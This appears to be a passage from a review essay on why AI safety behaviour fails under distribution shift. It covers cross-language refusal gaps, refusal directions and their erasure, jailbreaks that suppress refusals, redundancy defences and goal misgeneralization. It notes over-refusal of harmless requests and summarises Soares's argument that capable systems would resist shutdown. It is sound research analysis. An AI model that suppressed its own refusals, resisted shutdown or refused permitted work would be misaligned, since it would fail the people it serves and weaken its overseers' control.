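Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separated some of these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Examiners use it to work out from a table of right and wrong answers how able each student is and how hard each question is. Here the students are models and the questions are harmful prompts. The probability that model $j$ responds safely to prompt $i$ in language $L$ is

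$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad x = \alpha_i\big[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\big].$$

The model's general safety is $\theta_j$, and $\delta_{jL}$ is its advantage or handicap in language $L$. The prompt's difficulty in English is $\beta_i$. The language adds $\gamma_L$ to the difficulty of every prompt, and $\tau_{iL}$ is any extra difficulty specific to this prompt in that language. The parameter $\alpha_i$ determines how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero.

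In an invented example with $\alpha = 1$, $\theta = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, $x$ is 1.5 in English and the model responds safely 82% of the time. In a language with $\delta = -0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, $x$ drops to 1.0 and the rate to 73%. If this prompt also has $\tau = 1.5$ in that language, the rate drops to 38%. From the raw 38% alone, a developer wouldn't know whether to retrain the model in that language or look at that prompt.

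The data alone can't separate $\gamma$ from $\tau$. Adding 1 to $\gamma$ for Swahili and subtracting 1 from $\tau$ for every Swahili prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore chose 40 "anchor" prompts whose difficulty seemed to vary least between languages and held their $\tau$ close to zero. They also assumed that $\tau$ is small for most other prompts. In simulations, the method picked good anchors when the gaps between languages ran in both directions, but it did worse than random choice when half the prompts had gaps, all in the same direction. The estimates of a language's general difficulty and its effect on particular prompts therefore depend partly on these assumptions.

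Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute applied the same family of methods more widely in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They fitted such models to eight safety benchmarks, arguing that combined scores are hard to interpret when benchmarks duplicate one another.

### What drives the differences between languages

Zhang and colleagues used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. They tested 16 models, most of them at several sampling settings, for a total of 61 configurations. They ran every prompt ten times in each configuration, which produced 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 judged the responses, and human readers agreed with its safe-or-unsafe verdicts on at least 93% of a sample.

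English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 Grok configurations and all four DeepSeek ones. Several configurations of one model aren't independent evidence, but counting each model once gave about the same proportion (6 of 16). Grok models fulfilled 22% of the harmful requests in English and 12% in Bengali. GPT models tended to follow the expected pattern, with most failures in Swahili or Javanese.

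A model might seem safe in Bengali because it hadn't understood the request, which is another case of the ability confound. The researchers checked for this in the Grok models and found incomprehension in only 2.2% of responses. Correcting for it changed the success rates by less than one percentage point. The reversal also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations with a second set of prompts, although more of these were GPT configurations and fewer were Grok configurations than in the first set.

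Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, but it mattered much more in a few extreme cases. For example, one translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", which is harmless to explain. Native speakers found notable problems in 11% of the translations they checked in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They also examined 30 prompts with perfect translations but very large gaps, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as an American term that means little elsewhere. Large gaps were more common for physical harms, such as theft and weapons, than for abstract ones, such as discrimination.

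Some of the 315 prompts in MultiJail are not harmful. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. A language model rated 45 of the prompts as harmless or mostly harmless. A model that refuses every prompt is therefore over-refusing, and its perfect score is misleading.

Safety is therefore only loosely related to a language's share of the training data. The prompt-specific gaps fit the training-data explanation best. They exceeded the language's general effect for 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages, though the order of those seven didn't follow the amount of available text. Models also answered less consistently in low-resource languages, responding safely to a prompt on some attempts and unsafely on others. Testing each prompt only once is therefore least reliable in these languages, which testers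 also know least about.

Most of the 16 models were small, fast versions, and some, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, were already old. The newest were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast.

### Newer models and other languages

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated the MultiJail test on 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the models gave unsafe answers to 24.5% of prompts in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was no more than half a point for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The paper says the gap was within one point for all the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but its own figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8. All three companies have since replaced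 these models, so the results are not direct evidence about their current ones.

The earlier safety gap between English and low-resource languages may have closed only in the languages where people have tested for it. MultiJail's low-resource languages are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and developers have been able to train against its published prompts for years. *LSR* (2026) tested models on matched harmful prompts in English and four West African languages, including Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo. The models refused about 90% of the English prompts but only 35% to 55% of the others. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) used human ratings and found that safeguards were only slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with the weakest protection against jailbreaks.

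The drop from 90% to 35% isn't evidence of abrupt failure, because there is no scale for measuring the size of a shift between languages. Researchers can sort languages into high-resource and low-resource tiers, but there is no series of intermediate languages between English and Yoruba.

Even the direction of the effect can depend on how people phrase their requests. In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues tested 14 models in English and Korean on 1,235 tasks related to national security and public safety, using jailbreak tactics such as role-play. Switching to Korean lowered the average harm score by 10 points out of 100. When the researchers asked directly, without these tactics, the average difference in compliance between the two languages was only about one point. Compliance in Korean was 4.5 points lower than in English for the closed models from American companies but 6 points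 higher for the international open-weight models, so the differences largely cancelled out in the average.

The researchers suggest that the jailbreaks worked less well in Korean because people had refined them on English-language models. Something similar may have happened when Peng and colleagues' jailbreaks stopped working after small changes to the weights. In both cases the shift may have damaged the attack more than the defence. Some models also refused up to twice as many harmless requests in Korean, so part of the apparent gain in safety was over-refusal.

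In languages where a model is weak, poor writing can also distort test scores. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that tests based on free-form answers often confuse safety failures with basic grammatical errors. It instead compares the probabilities a model assigns to fixed alternative answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. This also provides a continuous measure, which most refusal tests lack.

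*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measured refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately. Models refused fewer harmful requests in lower-resource languages but still answered the harmless ones, so they had not simply stopped following instructions. Their internal activity still differed detectably between harmful and harmless requests, even in languages where they seldom refused. Strengthening the internal signal of harmfulness found in high-resource languages restored refusals in low-resource ones, although the signal had to be strengthened more than in high-resource languages. In these cases the models represented the request as harmful, but the signal was too weak to produce a refusal.

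## Inside the model: thresholds, single points of failure and redundancy

In some low-resource languages, a model's internal signal of harm is present but too weak to produce a refusal. This suggests that the model refuses when the signal is above a threshold and complies otherwise. If so, the shape of the failure curve depends on how much the signal varies from prompt to prompt, and on whether the model has one such signal or several that can each produce a refusal.

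### Finding a direction for refusal

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. The list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one set's average activations from the other's, as Huang and colleagues later did for their safety score:

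$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They did this at every layer and at each token position between the instruction and the answer, then kept the direction that controlled refusals best on a separate set of instructions.

A difference between averages doesn't prove that a direction causes refusals. The direction might only reflect, for example, that harmful instructions probably mention crime more often. So the researchers changed the activations while the models were running. When they erased the component along $r$ at every layer, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful instructions. When they added $r$ at a single layer, the models refused harmless ones. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. This suggests that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal in these models.

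Erasing any direction might change a model's answers, so a good test of the refusal direction includes erasing random ones. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) made this comparison for Qwen2.5-Omni, which accepts spoken requests. It measured the log-odds that the model would open its answer with a typical refusal word instead of a typical compliant one. Erasing the refusal direction at one layer lowered the log-odds by 7.1, which cuts the odds by a factor of about 1,200. Erasing a random direction never changed the log-odds by more than 0.02.

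Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. According to the literature review in *Minionese* (2026), *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) showed that models have families of directions that can each control refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) derived separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining a question that lacks necessary information. Many of these directions differed widely, but adding any of them had nearly the same effect. Adding more of a direction made the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal.

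Erasing the safety direction had a more selective effect. Safety refusals nearly disappeared, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety. One direction can therefore be a single point of failure for safety refusals in particular. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that languages share this direction, so a shift that weakened it could weaken refusals in all of them at once.

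### When refusals vanish together

Erasing a direction is all or nothing, so it can't show how refusals decline as the signal weakens. A simple model helps here. Suppose that, across the prompts a language model should refuse, the refusal signal follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The language model refuses whenever the signal exceeds a cut-off $c$. The mean signal is $\mu$ before any shift, and each unit of shift lowers it by 1. At shift size $s$, the failure rate is

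$$p(s) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{c - \mu + s}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The transition width is about $2.56\sigma$, as it was for a judge's cut-off, but this cut-off is inside the model and decides what the user receives, so the jump is real.

With $\mu = 10$ and $c = 0$, the failure rates are:

| Shift size | Signal varies little ($\sigma = 1$) | Signal varies widely ($\sigma = 5$) |
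|---|---|---|
| 0 | practically 0% | 2.3% |
| 5 | under 0.0001% | 16% |
| 9 | 16% | 42% |
| 11 | 84% | 58% |
| 15 | practically 100% | 84% |

When the signal varies little, refusals disappear almost together, over 2.6 units of shift, whereas they fade over 12.8 units when it varies widely. As with model B, the model that fails abruptly is safer at small shifts, which here means shifts below 10 units.

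Routine maintenance may make models more likely to fail abruptly. If a developer retrains a model on the prompts that fail first, the weakest signals get stronger and the spread between signals shrinks. The model becomes safer near its training distribution, but the developer loses the early failures that would have shown the mean signal falling.

The calculation assumes that a shift weakens the signal equally for every prompt. In practice the signal will probably weaken more for some prompts than for others, which widens the spread in signal strength and makes the average failure curve more gradual.

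### The refusal cliff in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked the refusal signal through this reasoning with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. They trained the probe on the last token before the answer to distinguish harmful requests that the model refused from harmless ones that it answered, and it was more than 95% accurate on validation examples. They then applied it to every token of the prompt and the reasoning, and called its estimated probability of refusal the refusal score.

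In models that did badly on safety tests, the score rose, levelled off and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which form a fixed marker that ends the reasoning. These models included a 7-billion-weight Qwen and an 8-billion-weight Llama, both of which had learned to reason from the outputs of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Before the drop, their scores were about as high as those of related, well-aligned models. Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models, which did better on safety tests, showed little or no drop, and their scores sometimes rose at the end. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop became smaller and the models refused more often.

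This "refusal cliff" is a drop from one token to the next within a single response. A failure curve compares different conditions, so the cliff doesn't imply that the failure rate would jump as conditions moved away from training.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the models intend to refuse and that something suppresses the intention at the last moment. The probe can't fully establish this, because it was trained only on harmful requests that were refused and harmless ones that were answered, so earlier in the reasoning it may be detecting harmfulness rather than an intention to refuse. *Minionese* describes work that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and showed that a model can keep representing a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses its refusal. The high scores before the drop could therefore mean that the model had recognised the harm but never decided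 to refuse.

The repairs are stronger evidence that something suppresses refusals. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers measured how much each head raised or lowered the refusal score at the drop. A few, mostly in deeper layers, lowered it strongly. Silencing 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. It had been about 32% on plain harmful requests in the two DeepSeek-trained models. The researchers warn that the same heads may serve other purposes, and silencing many of them can make the text collapse.

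Fine-tuning also worked. From a safety training set of 40,000 examples, the researchers picked the 700 on which the refusal score dropped furthest. Training on these reduced the attack success rate on plain harmful requests to 5% for the Llama model and 3% for the Qwen model, compared with 2.5% and 1% after training on the full set. Scores on two reasoning tests changed by at most about one point. The researchers didn't compare these examples with 700 chosen at random, so it's unclear whether selecting them by the size of the drop helped. But the result suggests that these models already had most of what they needed to refuse.

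### Parts that don't add up

*Localizing Safety Alignment* used the same DeepSeek-trained Qwen model, but added safety to it by copying in weights from RealSafe-R1-7B, a version with extra safety training. The researchers tested the hybrids on 100 harmful prompts that RealSafe refused and the original answered. Copying all the attention weights produced 8 refusals, while copying the feed-forward weights, the other main part of each layer, produced 61.

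A threshold is consistent with both this result and the finding that a few attention heads are responsible for the refusal cliff, although the two seem to conflict. Safety training may strengthen the refusal signal mainly through the feed-forward weights, while silencing certain heads may remove something that weakens it. Either change could raise the signal above the threshold.

The researchers also copied the feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers. In a second pair of models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, copying a single block had almost no effect. On one set of 30 harmful prompts, copying the eight blocks one at a time produced one refusal in total, while copying all eight together produced 17. A threshold would explain this if each block alone strengthened the signal too little to reach the cut-off.

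It would not explain why adding a block from the aligned model sometimes reduced refusals. The researchers added blocks one at a time, always choosing the one that increased refusals most. On the 100 prompts, refusals rose from 13 with one block to 29, 42, 52, 54 and 64, then fell to 61 with the seventh. Refusals also fell at some point in five of six searches on smaller sets of prompts, in one case from 8 to 4 out of 30.

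Some of these declines may mean little, because the last block is always the one that the search passed over at every earlier step, and a difference of three refusals in 100 could be chance. The prompts were also ones on which the two original models disagreed, so they don't represent ordinary use. Still, how much a block contributes evidently depends on which others are present. Testers who damage one part of a model at a time therefore can't add up the effects to predict the result when a shift affects several parts.

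### Fail-open and fail-closed

A safeguard is fail-open if it defaults to permitting when part of it breaks, and fail-closed if it defaults to refusing. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* argues that refusal in current models is fail-open. Erasing one refusal direction in each of four models raised the attack success rate on 200 harmful prompts from 1–2.5% to 60–92%. The models have other directions related to refusal, but these didn't make up for the loss.

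Jailbreaks seem to exploit the same weakness. Six kinds all reduced activity along the refusal direction in most cases, by up to 83%. One of them succeeded 82% of the time against a version of Gemma2-9B with additional refusal training. Restoring the direction while the model was answering reduced the success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%.

To fix this, they train a model to refuse in several independent ways. They find a direction whose removal disables refusal, erase it, and train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts without it. They also keep its answers to 4,700 harmless prompts close to those of the original model. They then find the direction the model now relies on, erase both, and train again. After ten rounds, they choose the version that best resists jailbreaks on a small set of held-out prompts.

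Across six jailbreaks and five models with 2 to 14 billion weights, the defence cut the average attack success rate from about 28% to 1.6%. The relative reduction ranged from 90.3% for Gemma2-9B to 97.3% for Gemma2-2B. Four rival defences had average success rates between 2.1% and 11.1%, though the difference between this defence and the best of them was not statistically significant.

The trained models complied with 88.5% of harmless requests, down from about 95% before. Nearly all of this drop came from harmless requests that look harmful, where average compliance fell from 92% to 80%. Compliance with ordinary instructions fell by about one percentage point. The rival defences did worse, at 71% to 78% overall. On a newer model, Granite-4.1-8B, compliance rose slightly while the attack success rate fell from 46% to 1.9%.

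The name "fail-closed" overstates what this method does. Training a model to refuse in several ways adds redundancy, but if all of those ways fail, the model still answers. A truly fail-closed model would refuse whenever its ability to recognise harm was impaired, and it would probably refuse many harmless requests as well.

### Three safeguards and a common cause

Redundancy works well when safeguards fail independently. If three safeguards each fail 20% of the time, and any one of them is enough to stop the harm, all three fail together in $0.2^3 = 0.8\%$ of cases. If one common cause accounts for every failure, all three fail together in 20% of cases.

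Even an occasional common cause of failure makes redundancy much less effective. Suppose that each of three safeguards fails in 20% of cases, including 5% in which a common cause disables all three. Even if the other three quarters of each safeguard's failures are independent, all three fail together in about 5.4% of cases, nearly seven times the 0.8% expected for fully independent safeguards.

The refusal directions learned by the fail-closed method are only partly independent in this sense. In Llama3-8B, the first five responded to harmful prompts, while the other five were almost inactive. Jailbreaks reduced activity along the first five by 10% to 58%. The researchers emphasise that no jailbreak shut down all five, and that the pattern differed between jailbreaks. But some jailbreaks weakened all five, the first two by more than half and the other three by 25% to 45%, so a common cause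 affected them all even where the model still refused.

In another test, the attacker had more control over the model than an ordinary user has and could get around the redundancy. Llama3-8B still failed 83.5% to 87.5% of the time after the training, even though it had the lowest average attack success rate of the five models in the main test, at 0.5%. Three of the other models failed at most 5.5% of the time under the same conditions, so the weakness isn't inherent in the method, but low failure rates in the main test didn't reveal which model had it.

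None of the five was a reasoning model. The refusal cliff suggests one possible common cause in reasoning models, where a few attention heads might weaken several refusal directions at the same point in the text. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Does redundancy make failure gradual?

Redundancy does not necessarily make a failure curve gentler. Suppose each of $n$ safeguards fails with probability $p(s)$ at shift size $s$, following the logistic curve of model A, which has a midpoint of 6 and a transition width of 4.4. If the safeguards fail independently at any given shift size, the probability that all of them fail is $p(s)^n$.

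| Number of safeguards | Failure rate at a shift of 3 | Midpoint | Transition width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.01% | 7.3 | 3.5 |
| 10 | practically 0% | 8.6 | 3.2 |

With more safeguards, a model can withstand a larger distribution shift before it fails, but the failure is somewhat more abrupt. By the time the combined failure rate becomes noticeable, most of the individual safeguards are already failing often. Detecting the decline earlier requires testing each safeguard separately.

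Failure can become more gradual if different requests depend on different safeguards. Losing one safeguard would then remove only some refusals, so the average failure rate would rise in steps. For a user whose requests all depended on the same safeguard, the refusals would still fail all at once.

In one of the fail-closed experiments, the researchers erased one, two and eventually all ten of the directions that Llama3-8B had learned, and the attack success rate rose only from 0% to 1%. They also trained a less redundant variant, which had to refuse without the newest direction but could still use the earlier ones. Its attack success rate climbed steadily from 0% to 97% as they erased more directions.

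This test doesn't show how the redundant model eventually fails, because the test never reached that point. The researchers also erased each direction completely, whereas the jailbreaks weakened several of them.

A different test did push some of the redundant models to failure, by disabling the individual processing units that mattered most for safety. Three of four original models reached attack success rates of at least 85% while losing less than 8% of their accuracy on general tests. The retrained versions lost about 19% before any of them passed 85%. This supports the view that redundant models can take more damage before they fail. A retrained model would also be less capable by the time its refusals were gone, which might reduce the harm of each failure. But the researchers plotted the attack success rate against lost accuracy, choosing the best trade-off at each level, so the results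 don't show whether refusals declined gradually or suddenly as the damage increased.

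## What the model does after its safety behaviour fails

How much harm a model can do after it stops refusing depends largely on which of its abilities survive the distribution shift. Grok 4 Fast refused less on very long inputs but did little harm, because its other abilities had also declined.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the possibilities with an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from game to game, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing reward for each wrong one. In training, a second player visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow that player.

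When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, its ability failed and it got stuck near the top of the map. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1. When they instead replaced the guide with one that always went in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it round every obstacle and collected penalty after penalty, even though it could observe its past rewards. This was much worse than being stuck, because the agent was still capable but pursued the wrong goal. If it had also kept the intended goal, it would have noticed the first penalty, left the guide and looked for the correct order itself.

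A software agent in an unfamiliar file system might lose track of its task and produce error messages, or it might competently delete everything it classes as clutter. A confused agent can still delete the wrong folder, but it is less likely than a competent one to get past a permission check to do so.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Researchers use the term "goal misgeneralization" for the failure with the wrong guide. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) defines it for agents that learn from rewards. Such an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in a new environment but still acts capably, as though pursuing a different reward.

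To make "as though" precise, they compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that the agent takes:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

Here $R$ ranges over possible goals and $d$ over "devices", simple rules that link each observation to an action without any goal. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each goal or device is before the path is observed. The agent counts as goal-directed if its path is more likely under the first sum than under the second. On a 20-by-20 grid, a simulated agent that kept heading for its target's old location had a probability of over 99.9% of being goal-directed. The probability was 7% for an agent that could follow only one route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice researchers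 judge goals by watching behaviour.

Shah and colleagues extend the definition to any system that learns, and add the condition that the model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little prompting or fine-tuning would get it to do the task well. If it isn't capable, the failure is one of ability. They don't require the model to represent a goal internally.

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization covers language models. They gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, ten example dialogues in which a computer asks the user for two unknown values and then evaluates an expression such as $j + o - 6$. Given $6 + 2$, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked, "What's 6?" It behaved as though its goal were to ask at least one question before answering. Shah and colleagues also list InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from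 OpenAI. Its developers wanted it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it could act as though its goal were to be informative even when that was harmful, which directly undermines safety behaviour.

A goal can also fail to varying degrees. In another of their experiments, an agent earned reward for collecting apples and could pick up shields against monsters. It trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step games, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples, though it didn't ignore apples entirely. An agent trained on 100-step games, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games.

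### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues also created the version of CoinRun in which an agent skilfully runs past a coin that is no longer in its usual place. They trained agents on 100,000 generated levels in which the coin was always beside the right-hand wall, and the only reward was 10 for reaching it.

To test whether the agent had learned to run right or to run to the wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. But the critic, a separate component that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall. These estimates did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. The two components had learned different wrong goals, so inspecting the critic would not have revealed where the agent was going.

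The researchers then trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Placing it randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. Even agents trained without any such levels missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin somewhat influenced their behaviour.

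This test varies the make-up of the training data in steps, with a different agent trained at each step. It can show how much relevant training a goal needs to survive a given shift, but not how one trained agent behaves as the shift grows. It also can't show whether the improvement was sudden, because the researchers tried no shares of relevant training data between 0% and 2%.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied this share from 0.001% to 10% in three maze games. In one, a mouse has to find cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner. Under standard training, the mouse kept acting as though its goal were the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. A game about keys and chests also needed about 10%, but a third game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, needed only about 1%,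 so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule.

The same paper explains why a small share of training levels with the cheese away from the corner may have no effect. Call this share $\alpha$, and suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training stops once the average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, and $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, it may produce a mouse that ignores the cheese. With $\alpha = 0.1\%$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$, such a mouse looks almost perfect in training, yet it could fail nearly every time in a world where the cheese is always elsewhere. The theorem shows only that this is possible, and which goal an agent learns also depends on which is easier to learn.

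One remedy is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score, because these levels expose a wrong goal. Every version the researchers tried prevented the failure in the corner game at a share of 1%. The most advanced version, which used a separate program to calculate the best achievable score, worked in all three games at every share above zero. When the method had to estimate that score from the agent's own attempts, one version did worse than standard training in the keys game. Developers of language models have no program that can calculate the best possible answer, so they would face the harder problem of estimating how good an answer could be.

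### Does ability or alignment generalise further?

CoinRun shows that an agent can keep its ability after a distribution shift but lose its goal. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares predicts that this will happen on a far larger scale with very capable AI systems. He expects that at some point an AI system will start to work well far outside its training, in fields such as physics and bioengineering, but that its alignment won't carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

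His main argument is that a system learns the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from many different training tasks, because those lessons rest on a simple logical structure. Improvement in one area therefore tends to make the system more competent in others. Nothing comparable moves its objective towards what its developers want, since it can use the same skills to pursue almost any objective. For instance, an engineering agent that miscalculates the load on a bridge will be able to detect the error from how the bridge behaves, but it can't learn from any measurement of the bridge that it should have cared more about the people underneath.

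Soares adds that a capable system would have reasons to resist some of its safety training. A habit of accepting shutdown, for example, conflicts with almost any objective the system could pursue by staying on. He draws an analogy with human evolution, in which natural selection gave people tastes, such as those for sex and food, that led them to reproduce. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms rather than adopting reproduction as their goal.

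If Soares is right, the loss of safety would be catastrophic in every respect. It would come with a sudden gain in ability, cause extreme harm and be irreversible, and earlier safety tests would have given false reassurance. But his case rests mainly on one historical analogy, to evolution. Evolution had no foresight, whereas developers can see a problem coming and change the training. Soares acknowledges this difference but doesn't think it is enough to prevent the failure.

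Beren Millidge argued the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He reasoned that judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about, and that a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people value before it is trained to act. It may therefore be able to judge what people would want in situations where it can't yet do much. In a January 2025 review of the dispute, Steven Byrnes traces much of the disagreement to what kind of AI each side has in mind. An AI that keeps learning on its own from real-world feedback fits Soares's argument better than a model that learns mostly from human text.

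However, a model may understand what people want and still not act on it. The models that rarely refused harmful requests in some languages still represented those requests as harmful. Millidge's argument predicts safe behaviour only if the model acts on what it knows.

In principle, researchers can measure a model's ability on harmless tasks and its safety on matched harmful ones along a single axis of shift. Safety failing at smaller shifts than ability would favour Soares, and the reverse would favour Millidge. Current evidence is mixed. As the context grew, GPT-oss-20b lost much of its safety but little of its ability, while Grok 4 Fast lost its ability faster than its refusals.

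Neither result tests the sharp left turn, which concerns systems whose abilities have just increased sharply. A more relevant test would use a model that suddenly became good at something its developers hadn't trained it to do. The result would support Millidge if the model respected its limits in the new area without further safety training, and Soares if it ignored them there but still behaved well in familiar areas. Soares says that models that answer moral questions well would not reassure him, and he concedes that this leaves little evidence that could change sceptics' minds in time. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence might change his own mind, as might seeing systems pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, though he can't yet specify the thresholds.

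### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Both sides of that dispute assume that a capable AI system will pursue something fairly steadily. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models' errors look like steady pursuit of a wrong goal or more like random accidents. They ran each model at least 30 times on most questions and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

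Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias but a variance of 16. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second, though both have the same total error.

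The researchers applied versions of this measure to multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, software repairs scored by automatic tests, and multiple-choice questions about AI risk. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. In every setting, errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. On the science questions and software repairs, attempts longer than the median were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent.

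As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion weights, their errors on easy questions became more consistent. Their errors on the hardest questions stayed about as incoherent or became more so, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

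Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that advanced AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but are less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. The blogger RobertM (2026) objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that their technical measure of incoherence isn't what people normally mean by the word, and that the experiments wouldn't support conclusions about future alignment whatever their results.

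The first objection is sound. An agent that avoids being switched off in ten runs out of ten, by a different route each time, looks incoherent if it is scored on its routes but perfectly consistent if it is scored on whether it is still running. The measure is also a ratio, so it can rise when a model becomes less erratic. If squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, incoherence rises from 20% to 50% although both kinds of error have shrunk. The paper notes that a model can have lower error and higher incoherence.

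Other critics question what the measurements show about the models. According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, the results also fit a plausible hypothesis unrelated to the particular models tested. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the single measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

The choice of tasks also limits the paper's conclusion. Hägele and colleagues believe that what training rewarded in their tasks did not seriously differ from what people wanted, and they worry that bias would dominate where it did. The tasks also included no change comparable to moving the coin. An agent that runs past the coin in nearly every level makes a consistent error, but that error would never show up on a benchmark where the coin stays by the wall.

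Still, the distinction helps in choosing a remedy. The researchers found that averaging over $E$ attempts cut the variance of o4-mini's answers roughly in proportion to $1/E$ but left the bias unchanged. Similarly, if a model gives an unsafe answer 20% of the time, independently on each attempt, a majority vote of three attempts is unsafe 10.4% of the time, but voting doesn't help if the model gives an unsafe answer every time. Agents can seldom use this remedy because they usually can't reset the world between attempts.

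### What a model falls back on

Some systems may fall back on a default answer when an input is unfamiliar. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs moved further from the training data, the outputs of image and text models often drifted towards a constant. This constant was close to the answer that would do best on the training data if a model had to give the same answer to every input. They attribute the drift to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker activity inside the network, so that terms that don't depend on the input determine more of the output.

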